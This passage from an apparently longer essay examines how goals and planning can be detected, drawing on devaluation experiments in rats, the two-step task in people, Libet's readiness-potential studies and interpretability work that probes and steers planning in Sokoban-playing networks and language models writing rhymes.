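A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that chooses at random scores 0. The score doesn't change if we double every utility, and it is always 0 for a goal the system can't affect. When the goal is unknown, the same method can search a set of possible utility functions for the one that predicts best. Scores from different tasks are hard to compare because a longer task gives more opportunities to display a goal and so has a higher maximum.

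A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and suggest making the score negative for anything that does worse than chance. This would separate the two mice by what they achieve, but it wouldn't show what they want, because a mouse that wanted cheese and misread its smell would get the same negative score as one that hated cheese.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of this kind can be objective. In one of their examples, there is no cheese, so they say a mouse wandering at random can't be told apart from one looking for cheese. The measure gives both mice a score of 0, which seems right if the score represents evidence of a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in that situation, so it doesn't show that the mouse has no goal.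 This is true, but an experimenter could test for the goal by putting cheese in the maze.

Their more serious point is about how goals are described. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in it, or just to stop being hungry, and all of these goals would lead to the same behaviour in the maze. An experimenter can tell any two of them apart, for instance by swapping the cheese for bread, but there will always be finer distinctions that nobody has tested.

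With two mice, each one's best move may depend on what the other does, and a mouse that turns away from the cheese might be bluffing. The observer then has to model what each mouse thinks about the other, and the calculation quickly becomes too large. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system.

That conclusion seems correct, but it is less damaging than it sounds. Once someone has specified the variables and the candidate goals, how well each goal predicts the behaviour is a matter of fact, and some will predict it much better than others. The choice of candidates still depends on the observer. Ward and colleagues' test has the same limitation, since it can find an intention only among the outcomes the model includes.

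These measures can also fail to distinguish an agent that doesn't want something from one that can't get it. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Everitt and others that addresses this. The researchers measure what the agent can do in controlled tasks, calculate how well it could perform with those abilities, and compare this with how well it actually performs. A large gap suggests that the agent isn't trying very hard.

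### A model trained to read beliefs and desires

Doering and colleagues tried a more direct solution. They trained a neural network on agents whose beliefs and desires were known. They simulated pedestrians walking between 24 places of six kinds, such as places to eat and places to attend class. Each pedestrian had fixed preferences and might wrongly believe that a few of the places were closed. On every trip, the pedestrian picked a kind of place, chose one of that kind that he believed was open, and took a nearly direct route to it.

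The network received ten past trips by a pedestrian, five recent trips and the first part of the current one. It inferred preferences from the past trips and beliefs from the contrast between past and recent trips. If a pedestrian used to visit a café often and no longer does, they may think it has closed. The part of the network that predicted the destination received only the current path and these inferred preferences and beliefs. Doering and colleagues could therefore edit an inferred belief or preference and see how the prediction changed.

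Halfway through a trip, the network predicted the right destination 36% of the time for both familiar and new pedestrians. A hand-built version of inverse planning, which was given a good model of how the pedestrians moved, was right 35% of the time for familiar pedestrians and 40% for new ones. By the end of the trip, the hand-built version was right 93% of the time for familiar pedestrians, compared with 56% for the network.

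The network learned preferences much better than beliefs. When Doering and colleagues replaced the inferred preferences with a preference for one kind of place, the probability of a destination of that kind rose by about 0.34. When they changed the belief about the actual destination from open to closed, its probability fell by only about 0.02. Prediction accuracy barely changed when they removed the part of the network that inferred beliefs, partly because each pedestrian had at most five false beliefs, which left little to learn from. Doering and colleagues also gave the simulated pedestrians the same edits and let them choose again. The network's first guess matched the new choice 6% to 22% of the time, and its top five guesses included it 33% to 47% of the time.

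These results are consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the simulator supplied the correct beliefs and desires during training. Doering and colleagues say they don't claim that anyone could recover these from behaviour alone. Data on real people lacks such labels, so the researchers suggest looking for events that change beliefs at a known time. If passengers change their route only after a transport company announces a closure, the announcement probably changed their beliefs but not their destination.

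## Evidence from animals and people

Psychologists have tested the links of the chain in animals and people by changing one link at a time and watching whether behaviour changes.

### Making the food worthless

*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard test, which Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed in 1981. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, the experimenters *devalue* the pellets by letting the rats eat until they are full or by making them feel sick after eating some. Finally, the rats return to the lever, which no longer delivers food.

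If a rat presses the lever because it wants a pellet and expects pressing to produce one, it should now press less. It has never pressed the lever and got a pellet it disliked, so it can only do this by combining two things it learned separately, that pressing produces pellets and that it dislikes them. Mr Jones does the same when his doctor tells him that coffee no longer works and he stops wanting to walk to the café. Psychologists call the rat's pressing *goal-directed* if it presses less, and a *habit* if it presses as much as before. The lever or the cage triggers a habit whether or not the rat still wants the pellets.

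The test depends on withholding the food, because otherwise a rat with a habit could learn to stop pressing the lever. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* reports such a habit in rats that had earlier received amphetamine. After the food had made them sick, they went less often to the tray where it used to arrive, which showed that they liked it less. But they pressed the lever as often as rats that still liked the food. The rats in the control group cut back only when the lever delivered food again.

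A rat might also press less because it is full or unwell, regardless of what it expects. Experimenters can check this by training rats on two levers that deliver different foods and then devaluing only one food, since a general effect such as tiredness would reduce pressing on both levers. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, 30 rats in three groups took such a test after filling up on one of the foods. During the first five minutes, when neither lever produced anything, all three groups pressed less on the lever for the food they had just eaten than on the other.

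Adams found that moderately trained rats press the lever less once the food is devalued, but extensively trained rats keep pressing. The usual explanation is that repetition gradually shifts control from the brain's goal-directed system to its habit system. Damage to different parts of a rat's brain can impair one kind of control without impairing the other, which supports this explanation.

But long training doesn't always produce a habit. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* describes 44 rats that pressed a lever for alcohol. Drinking alcohol beforehand reduced their pressing after 50 training sessions, and still did after at least 100. Some rats became less sensitive to this devaluation over time, while others became more sensitive. De Wit and colleagues also cite evidence that rats trained with a choice between two responses remain goal-directed even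 after extensive training.

### Giving food whether or not the rat presses

Experimenters can instead keep the food's value the same and remove the connection between pressing and food. In this procedure, called *contingency degradation*, food arrives just as often when the animal doesn't press as when it does. The rats in the cocaine study, for instance, had a 0.05 probability of food in each second whether or not they pressed, so pressing didn't change their chance of food.

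A goal-directed rat should press less, because pressing no longer makes a difference. A rat that repeats whatever it was doing before food arrived may keep pressing, since food still sometimes follows a press. But free food also fills the animal up, which could itself reduce pressing. *Controlling one's world* describes a control for this in monkeys that touched a screen for juice. In some sessions, the free juice was the same kind they were working for, and in others a different kind. Either kind could satisfy their thirst, but only free juice of the same kind removed their reason to touch the screen.

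In *Striatal Acetylcholine Dip-Rebound Is Induced by Direct-Pathway Neurons and Encode Action-Outcome Contingency* (2026), mice that had learned to press for food began to receive it at random, about every 80 seconds, whether or not they pressed. After eight days they pressed much less, but they visited the food tray as often as before, so they still wanted the food. This is weaker evidence of prediction than a devaluation test, because eight days is long enough for an unrewarded habit to fade.

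By contrast, the rats in *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* failed both tests. They kept pressing the lever when the experimenters degraded the contingency and when they devalued the food. The title suggests this was because the lever's insertion had become a strong cue for pressing.

An animal or person could also pass one test and fail the other. Suppose someone has stored a prediction of where each action eventually leads, but not the steps in between. She can respond at once if the final outcome loses its value, but if one of the steps changes, her prediction will be wrong until she relearns it. Momennejad (2017) reports two experiments in which people adapted better to changed rewards than to changed sequences of events. So a person who passes a devaluation test must have predicted the outcome, but she may not have worked through the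 steps when she chose.

### The two-step task

*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a game for studying planning in people. In each round, the player first chooses between two symbols, A and B. A usually leads to situation X and B to situation Y, but each leads to the other situation 30% of the time. Psychologists call the usual results *common* transitions and the others *rare* ones. In X or Y, the player chooses between two more symbols and may win money. The chances of winning change slowly, so there is always something to learn.

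The informative rounds are those in which a rare transition leads to a win. Suppose a player values X and Y at 0.5 each. She chooses A, unexpectedly lands in Y and wins, so she raises her value for Y to 0.6. If she plans, her first options are now worth:

A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

She should switch to B, because B is the better way to get back to Y. A player who simply repeats what led to a reward will choose A again. Researchers call the first kind of control *model-based* and the second *model-free*, and the two differ only after rare transitions:

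| What happened after choosing A | Model-free player | Model-based player |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | More likely to repeat A | More likely to repeat A |
| Common transition, no win | Less likely | Less likely |
| Rare transition, win | More likely | Less likely |
| Rare transition, no win | Less likely | More likely |

Seventeen people played 201 rounds each, and as a group they showed both patterns. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but the effect also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. Daw and colleagues then fitted a model that treated each player's choices as a weighted mix of the two kinds of control. The median weight was 39% for model-based values and 61% for model-free values.

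Brain scans taken during this task gave some reason to doubt that the two systems are separate. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region involved in learning from reward, reflected both model-free and model-based predictions, although many researchers had thought the region used only model-free ones. It reflected model-based predictions more strongly in people whose choices did too. The task can't show when planning happens, because a player might work out what a win in Y means for B as soon as she wins, or while resting, rather than when she next has to choose.

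### Did the players misunderstand the game?

In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) argue that people who look partly model-free may be planning with a mistaken model of the game. According to *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, they had set out to study habits but got results that neither model-free nor model-based control could explain. They concluded that their participants had misunderstood the task, so they replaced the abstract instructions with a story that gave a reason for every rare transition. In one version, the player is a musician who travels by magic carpet to play for genies on two mountains.

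People looked much more like planners with the stories. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) reported median model-based weights of 0.76 and 0.79 for two story versions with a total of 45 players. The median was 0.39 in the original study and 0.27 in a repetition with 206 people.

They also simulated players that always planned but misunderstood the game. One kind moved its old value 80% of the way to the new result after a common transition, but only 20% after a rare one. If such a player values X and Y at 0.5 and chooses A, a win in X raises X to 0.9, which puts A ahead of B by 0.16. A win in Y raises Y to only 0.6, which puts A behind by 0.04. Averaged over the two cases, winning makes the player more likely to repeat A. The standard analysis therefore classifies it as partly model-free, though it has no model-free part.

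The opposite mistake is also possible. The same researchers showed in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* that small changes to the game can make a purely model-free player look like a planner.

Not everyone accepts that mistaken models explain the earlier results. When other researchers gave the genie story to 59 people, they again found a mixture of the two kinds of control, even after excluding anyone who failed a quiz about the game. Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and Maia (2022) gave their 67 healthy volunteers no explanation. The volunteers played a simpler version in sessions of 300 rounds, and at first just tended to repeat choices that had led to a reward. By the third session, only 10 of the 67 were detectably using model-based control. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues also tested three models of players who plan with false beliefs, and all three fitted the choices worse than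 the usual models did.

These volunteers had nevertheless begun to learn how the game worked. In the first session, they took 399 milliseconds on average to press the second key after a common transition and 514 after a rare one, so they already expected the common result. They had some of the knowledge needed for planning but didn't yet use it to make their first choice, a possibility that Richens and colleagues' theorem about world models left open. Planning increased sharply once the researchers explained the game.

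More recent work also suggests that simple reinforcement affects people's choices even when they know that what was reinforced is irrelevant. *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* reanalyses data from players who had been told, in a story, that the position of a symbol on the screen didn't matter. After a win, they were still more likely to choose whatever appeared in the same position. Players who mistakenly believed that position mattered could also behave this way, but the instructions had specifically ruled that belief out.

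The instructions clearly account for some of the apparently model-free behaviour, but perhaps not all of it, and whatever remains may not be habit. *Does the Habit Theory of Addictions Extend to Disordered Gambling?* cites several studies in which people who kept responding for a devalued outcome showed less model-based control in the two-step task, which suggests they were worse at planning rather than that they had stronger habits.

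### Trying to create habits in people

If Adams's result holds for people, long practice should make them less sensitive to devaluation. In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported this in 31 people who pressed keys for snacks. Those who trained for three days kept pressing for a snack they had eaten their fill of, while those who trained for one day pressed less. De Wit and colleagues then tried five times to produce habits through practice, twice by repeating Tricomi's experiment:

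| Task | People | Shorter training | Longer training | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 | The experimenters disconnected the electrode on one wrist |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 | They removed one earpiece |
| Press a key to win coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 | They announced that some coins now cost points |
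| Press a key for snacks (New York) | 64 | 1 day, about 1,900 presses | 3 days, about 8,600 | Participants ate as much of one snack as they wanted |
| Press a key for snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | 1 day, about 2,100 presses | 3 days, about 11,400 | The same |

In all five experiments, people responded less for outcomes that had lost their value. In the first, responses to the signal for the disconnected wrist fell by 74 percentage points on average, compared with 2 points for the other wrist. But longer training did not reliably make people less sensitive to the loss of value. The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect, yet the people who had trained the most adjusted as well as those who had trained the least. In each of the last three experiments, the data were about four times as probable under a model without an effect of training as under a model with one.

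People in the snack experiments still pressed quite often for the snack they no longer wanted, so they may have formed habits to some degree. De Wit and colleagues suggest that healthy people can override such habits when they concentrate on a simple task. Tricomi's participants lay in a noisy brain scanner, and the stress may have made it harder to override their habits. At the start of each day, de Wit and colleagues also reminded participants that they could stop pressing, whereas Tricomi's three-day group had heard this only on the first day.

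Three days may also be too short. In one diary study, people took 66 days on average to form a new habit, and some took 254. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* trained people through a game on their phones instead of in a laboratory, and longer training did make them less sensitive to devaluation. But the most engaged players tended to remain goal-directed despite practicing more and earning more rewards, so repetition can't be the whole explanation.

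A field experiment that de Wit and colleagues describe gives clearer evidence that a familiar setting can trigger an action. People with a strong habit of eating popcorn in the cinema were more likely to eat stale popcorn there, but the habit made no such difference in a meeting room. The popcorn was equally stale in both places, which suggests that the cinema prompted them to eat, rather than the prospect of good popcorn.

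### Changing people's intentions

The experiments described so far changed either the result of an action or the value of that result. Psychologists have also tried changing people's intentions to see whether their behaviour changes.

Surveys can't settle whether intentions cause actions. *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (2025) combines 109 samples totalling more than 47,000 people and finds a correlation of 0.41 between intending to exercise and exercising. The square of this correlation is about 0.17, so differences in intention statistically account for roughly a sixth of the variation in exercise. But someone who has exercised for years will probably both intend to exercise and do it, and her past exercise could explain both.

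Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran therefore reviewed 47 experiments in which researchers changed people's intentions and then measured their behaviour. *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1)*, a study of vaccination in Hong Kong, summarises such a review, in which a medium-to-large change in intention led, on average, to only a small-to-medium change in behaviour. By convention, a medium effect is 0.5 standard deviations and a small one is 0.2. If scores are normally distributed, a medium effect lifts the average person above 69% of those who didn't get the treatment, and a small one above 58%.

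This is stronger evidence that intentions cause actions than a correlation would be, but it isn't conclusive. A leaflet that strengthens someone's intention to get vaccinated may also remind her to go or tell her where the clinic is, and some of its effect on her behaviour would then bypass the intention. Intentions also often fail to produce actions. The Hong Kong study also cites an estimate by Sheeran that about 47% of people who intend to do something don't do it.

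People's intentions sometimes change without any apparent change in their behaviour. In *#LetsUnlitterUK*, a campaign increased people's intentions to post messages against littering, but an exploratory analysis found no effect on how much they posted. Researchers disagree about whether measuring intentions alone is useful. In a 2025 exchange about climate campaigns, Dablander and colleagues said that studies must measure behaviour to support meaningful conclusions. In *Reply to Dablander et al*, Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) agreed that changing behaviour is a key goal but said it isn't the only valid one. Webb and Sheeran's result partly supports Dablander and colleagues, since a campaign's effect on intentions will usually overstate its effect on behaviour.

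One way to narrow the gap is to specify when and where to act. An *implementation intention* has the form "if situation X arises, then I will do Y", such as "if I come home from work, then I will go jogging". *Instant habits versus flexible tenacity* reports that plans of this kind help people act on their goals. One explanation is that the plan links a situation to an action in memory, so that coming home prompts the jog much as the cinema prompts people to eat popcorn. The person gets some of the benefits of a habit without having to repeat the action first. (If so, a deliberate choice has set up a response that later needs little deliberation.)

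If-then plans work less well against strong habits. *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* describes work by Webb and colleagues in which people practised detecting targets for five days until they responded automatically. An if-then plan disrupted this response but didn't break unwanted smoking habits. In another experiment, people made fewer mistaken key presses with a plan about the signal they would see than with a plan about the outcome they wanted to avoid. A planning technique had no effect in De Wit and colleagues' coin experiment.

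How well intentions work may also depend on how well a person plans. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* connects goal-directed control in a two-step task with how much drinking intentions affected the daily lives of people with alcohol use disorder. The study used a detailed story to avoid misunderstandings but still lists the doubts about the task as a limitation.

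### Does a conscious intention come too late?

Even if intentions affect behaviour over days or weeks, a conscious decision to move might not cause the movement. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment by Benjamin Libet, who asked people to flex a finger whenever they felt like it and to report when they became aware of deciding to. He also recorded the *readiness potential*, a slow change in the brain's electrical activity that can start about two seconds before a voluntary movement. It began several hundred milliseconds before the time people reported for their decision. Many readers concluded that the brain starts the movement unconsciously and the conscious decision comes too late to cause it.

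The timing alone doesn't show that the decision has no effect. People reported that they decided before the finger moved, so the earlier brain activity could have caused the decision, and the decision could have caused the movement. To show that the decision has no effect, an experimenter would have to change or prevent it while leaving the earlier brain activity unchanged, but Libet only measured when each event occurred.

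*The performance of mind* (2026) adds that Libet's participants had consciously decided to move before the readiness potential began, because they had agreed to flex a finger at some point. They became aware of exactly when they would move only later. In Bratman's terms, they had a partial plan that left the timing open.

Aaron Schurger questions whether the readiness potential reflects a decision. In his model, brain activity drifts up and down at random, with a slight upward push because the person knows she is supposed to move at some point. The activity also leaks away, so it tends to fall back after a rise. The person moves when the activity reaches a threshold.

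His explanation depends on how researchers measure the potential. A single recording is too noisy, so they line up many recordings at the moment of movement and average them. Suppose a signal goes up or down by one unit at each step, with equal probability, and the finger moves as soon as the signal reaches a threshold. The signal must have been one unit below the threshold one step before the movement, two units below two steps before, and either one or three units below three steps before. The average recording therefore climbs towards the threshold even though the signal was never more likely to go up than down, so the start of the climb doesn't correspond to any decision.

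According to *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement*, Schurger and his colleagues place the decision about 150 milliseconds before the movement, close to when people say they became aware of deciding. If they are right, most of the gap that Libet found disappears. *Nonstationary Stochastic Dynamics Underlie Spontaneous Transitions between Active and Inactive Behavioral States* reports that the model satisfactorily fits recordings of brain activity before spontaneous movements. The model can also explain how long people wait before moving. In *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time* (2018), Schurger examined a version in which the random activity at one moment resembles the activity just before it, as it does in real brains.

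A good fit doesn't rule out the older explanation, since gradual preparation for a movement would also produce a gradual climb. *Slow Accumulations of Neural Activities in Multiple Cortical Regions Precede Self-Initiation* finds activity building up in sensory, association and motor areas several seconds before a movement. The paper proposes that this accumulation produces the movement, but a build-up alone can't show whether it started by chance or with an unconscious decision. *Probing for intentions* (2025) concludes that the early part of the readiness potential doesn't reflect awareness of preparing to move. That is evidence against treating this early part as a sign of a conscious intention, but the finding fits an unconscious decision as well as it fits random drift.

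The choice in Libet's task is also unusual, because it makes no difference when the person moves her finger. If the 9.05 and the 9.15 would suit Mr Jones equally well, a random fluctuation might determine which train he takes. It would be much more surprising if a fluctuation determined whether he went to the meeting, since he has a reason to go.

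## Evidence from trained neural networks

Researchers can read every number inside an artificial neural network and change any of them while it runs, which they cannot do with a rat's brain. This lets them test whether a network plans, whereas the theorems about world models show only that an observer could extract predictions from a capable agent's policy. To show that a network plans, researchers need to find an internal representation of a future action or outcome, alter it, and see the network's present action change in a way that fits the alteration. The change has to fit because any sort of damage can alter behaviour. If researchers change the representation to encode going left and the agent only moves erratically, the experiment has shown very little.

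### Reading a plan and changing it

As a network runs, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a small model trained to predict something, such as the agent's next turn, from these activations. *Steering* means adding numbers to the activations to push them towards a chosen reading. In *activation patching*, researchers run the network on two inputs and copy some activations from one run into the other.

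A successful probe is weaker evidence of planning than a successful intervention, because a network can contain information that it never uses. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its outputs far in advance, although counting in twos takes no planning.

### Steering a network that plays Sokoban

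The most detailed tests use Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a type of network that learns the game from reward alone. It has no built-in world model or search procedure, yet it plays Sokoban better than programs like MuZero, which have both.

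The network's memory is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers. The network runs through the layers three times before every move. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, from a square's 32 numbers, the direction from which the agent will next step onto that square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. The possible outputs were up, down, left, right and never.

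These probes did far better than probes given the board itself. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps of a level, the arrows became more accurate during the wait, although nothing on the board had moved.

Researchers can also use the same probes to change the plan. A probe scores each possible answer by multiplying the square's numbers by a set of weights and adding up the results, then gives the answer with the highest score. Suppose a square had only two numbers, 1.5 and 1, and the probe used the first as its score for "left" and the second as its score for "never". The probe would give "left", but adding 1 to the second number would change its answer to "never". Bush and colleagues used the probes' real weights to make this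 kind of change and watched what the agent did.

They built levels with a short route and a long route, and the agent normally took the short one. In some levels the agent itself had to walk the route, and in others it had to push a box along it. The researchers steered the squares on the short route towards "never", and steered one square towards the direction that began the long route. They counted a success when the agent solved the level by the long route, and compared the results with steering in random directions. There were 200 levels of each type:

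| Layer steered | Agent walks the long route | Same, random steering | Box goes the long route | Same, random steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The other results are convincing, but the box result in layer 1 is not very convincing, because random steering also worked fairly often and its success varied widely between random directions. The researchers specified only the start of the long route, and the network computed the rest. In the examples they show, the probes then decoded a new plan that followed the long route, so the steering seems to have changed the plan and not just the next step.

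### Harder levels and time to think

The levels in that experiment were simple and made by hand. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke et al., 2024) used standard hard levels, which an agent can't solve by just pushing each box to the nearest target. Its probe for box movements predicted at least 90% of the moves 50 steps before they happened.

Changing the plan was harder here. When the researchers set the probe's reading to a different direction, the box went that way 49% of the time on average. The network tended not to follow changes that would have got the box stuck. To allow for this, the researchers also tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if the box took any of them without getting obviously stuck. By this measure, the success rate was 82.5%. When they stopped steering the network towards a poor plan, it usually found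 a better one and followed it.

Probes for the agent's own movements had an average effect of only 7%, although steering those movements had worked in over 90% of levels in a different test by Bush and colleagues. An agent on an open board can take different routes, but on a hard level the required box movements determine most of its actions. The box plan therefore seems to matter most.

Taufeeque and colleagues also studied why the agent sometimes walks in a circle early in a level, returning to where it started without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points with every step. They found 13,702 such cycles and propose that the agent is gaining time to plan. Its plan is worse than usual when a cycle begins, and improves about 60% faster during cycles than at other times. Making the network wait six steps before its first move removed about three quarters of the early cycles. It also raised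 the share of levels solved by 4.7%, mainly because the agent no longer pushed its first box too soon.

In a further test, new networks were trained with the option of standing still, which carried a smaller penalty than moving. They stood still in place of many of the cycles. This is good evidence that most of the pacing serves to give the network time to think. Bratman's agents also have to decide how long to think before acting, but their world can change while they do, whereas a Sokoban board stays the same until the agent moves.

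### How the network builds its plan

Probes can pick up activations that merely accompany a plan, so Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues examined the network's 96 memory channels directly in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). Each channel holds one number for every square. In 59 of the channels, which they call *path channels*, a high value on a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. For example, a high value in one channel might mean that a box on that square will move right.

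They tested this by erasing the information the channels carried over from earlier steps, while letting the network recompute the channels from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels produced a 57.6% drop in the solve rate, compared with a 10.5% drop for the other 37. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference, since erasing a random 37 of them still produced a 41.3% drop.

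The researchers also edited the channels to make the agent take a different action. Editing the box channels worked 86% of the time and editing the agent channels 53%, compared with 82.5% and 21% for the earlier probes. Editing the channels that hold only the next action worked almost 100% of the time, but this is weak evidence of planning because these channels are the last stage before the move.

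Having found where the plan is, they could trace how the network makes it:

1. The network marks the first step of a possible path next to each box, and the last step next to each target.
2. Fixed connections between neighbouring squares extend each path, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They favour straight lines over turns.
3. A wall or other obstacle produces a negative value. The same connections carry it back along the path, which erases the path's last few steps and leaves room for another.
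4. Where two paths leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one wins.

The connections in the second step contain part of a world model, since they encode where a box ends up after a push. They developed through training by reward, although the network was not trained to make predictions. The network had trained on boards 10 squares wide, but when the researchers strengthened these connections by a factor of 1.4, it could solve a level 40 squares wide. They also found the main parts of the mechanism in four other networks they had trained separately.

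### Whether the network compares plans

An agent can follow a plan without ever considering another one. To show that the network also compares consequences, researchers would have to find alternative plans represented inside it and a mechanism that selects among them by their expected consequences. The three papers differ on whether this happens.

Bush and colleagues think the network searches from both ends at once and evaluates what it finds. They show cases in which it first plans a direct route, then replaces it with a longer one when the direct route proves impossible, or sends a box to a different target. They picked these examples by eye, and an agent could revise a plan this way without ever comparing two plans.

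In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several partial or complete plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in this sense. They found no sign that it held two plans at once, and they couldn't find a value for each plan with any probe. The levels on which the network needed more thinking time were also not the ones on which a standard search program has to examine more positions.

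The 2025 paper did find two plans active at once. In a level with two equally good routes to the target, both were active at first, but the slightly stronger one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections through which the routes compete, both stayed active. The paper likens a path's strength to an estimate of its value, because targets strengthen paths and obstacles weaken them.

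The network compares routes only in a limited way. Mr Jones gave the train 70 and the car 65, so he could have said how much better the train was, but the network's activations don't represent that a longer path loses more points. The network usually picks the shorter route because it takes the first path to connect a box to a target, and shorter paths connect sooner. The researchers confirmed this by using the timing to make the agent take the longer of two paths. The network does reject routes because of where they would lead, but nobody has shown that it scores outcomes and picks the best.

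There is less evidence about its goal. The network builds paths backwards from the targets, as we would expect if it aims to put boxes on them. But a probe for the next target had an average causal effect of under 5% in the 2024 study. A better test would be to edit the channels that mark the targets, so that an empty square registers as a target, and see whether the agent pushes a box there.

### Planning a rhyme

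Language models write one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time, and are first trained to predict the next token in existing text. They can still produce text that seems to need planning, such as rhyming couplets. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. In the paper's example, the first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model's second line ends with "starving rabbit".

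Representations of possible rhyming words were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed these and inserted one for a different word, the model ended the line differently and changed the words leading up to the ending to fit. The same change elsewhere in the text had no effect. This evidence meets the test for a plan very well, but it comes from one model whose inner workings outsiders can't examine.

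Hanna and Ameisen also looked for planning in open models, with a stricter definition. They require the model to have an internal representation of a future word that causes it both to write that word later (*forward planning*) and to write earlier words that prepare for it (*backward planning*). Suppose a model is writing "the capital of Texas is Austin" and already represents "Austin" when it reaches "Texas". If removing that representation stops it from writing "Austin", it has planned forward. It probably hasn't planned backward, because it would have written "is" anyway.

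The experiments used five sizes of the Qwen-3 model, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). In the simplest task, the model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The right continuation is "an accountant", so the model has to determine the noun before it can choose between "a" and "an". The largest model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest always chose "a".

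The 14-billion-parameter model contained representations of words like "accountant" before it wrote the article that precedes them. Setting these representations to zero made "an" less likely in cases the model had got right, and multiplying them by five made it more likely in cases the model had got wrong. The changes had almost no effect when the right answer was "a", presumably because the model writes "a" by default.

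When Hanna and Ameisen changed the representation of "accountant" but prevented the rest of the network from responding, the effect on the word "an" became much weaker. Most of the effect must therefore pass through other steps, such as representations that stand for "say *an*", rather than through a direct association between the two words. The model might instead be treating "an accountant" as a single long word, but that is less plausible for sentences like "there is 1 dog left", where they also found planning. The result seems sound, although it shows planning only one word ahead.

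### Rhymes that are readable but unused

The same models showed much less planning on couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model found a proper rhyme about 60% of the time. When Hanna and Ameisen steered it towards a different rhyme at the end of the first line, it produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so its forward planning was moderately reliable.

One study tested for backward planning using second lines that a model had written while steered toward a new rhyme, along with the original second lines. The last word was removed from each line, and the steered model had to fill it in. If the steered lines had been written to lead up to the new rhyme, the model should have found that rhyme more easily after them, but it was equally successful with both sets. The model seems to write most of the line with little preparation for its ending, then look back for the rhyme when it gets close.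 In ordinary prose, steering made the larger models prepare a short phrase, such as "in the night", in only a few cases.

*What's the plan?* (2026) reports more planning. It covers 23 open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters and finds that steering alters both forward and backward planning. It also reports that the same method can change the answer to a question, such as "whale". Some of the disagreement may come from how strictly each study judges backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen's steering also changed the words in the middle of the line, but they counted this as a failure because the new words didn't make the new rhyme any easier.

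Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, separate what researchers can read from what the model uses. They studied 14 models from three families. In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break predicted the coming rhyme well. They then ran each model on pairs of first lines with different endings, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied activations from one run to the other, either at the rhyme word or at the line break. The table shows how often the second line then rhymed with the other ending, when they replaced all the layers at once:

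| Model | Activations replaced at the rhyme word | Activations replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In Qwen and Llama, the information at the line break could be read out but did not affect the rhyme. These models use the word "fright" itself when they produce a rhyme for it. Only Gemma used the information at the line break, as Claude had. Around the 30th of its 62 layers, control of the rhyme passes from the rhyme word to the line break. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five *attention heads*, the components that bring information forward from earlier text. Smaller Gemma models showed no such transfer.

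The 67% is rough because it comes from only five pairs of lines with 20 samples each. The experiment also doesn't test whether Gemma chooses the middle of the line to suit the ending. But the contrast with the other models is too large to be an accident, and it shows that relying on probes alone could have led to a badly wrong conclusion. Size doesn't explain the difference, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma. It is still unknown whether much larger models plan their rhymes as Claude does.

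### An agent's map and its moves

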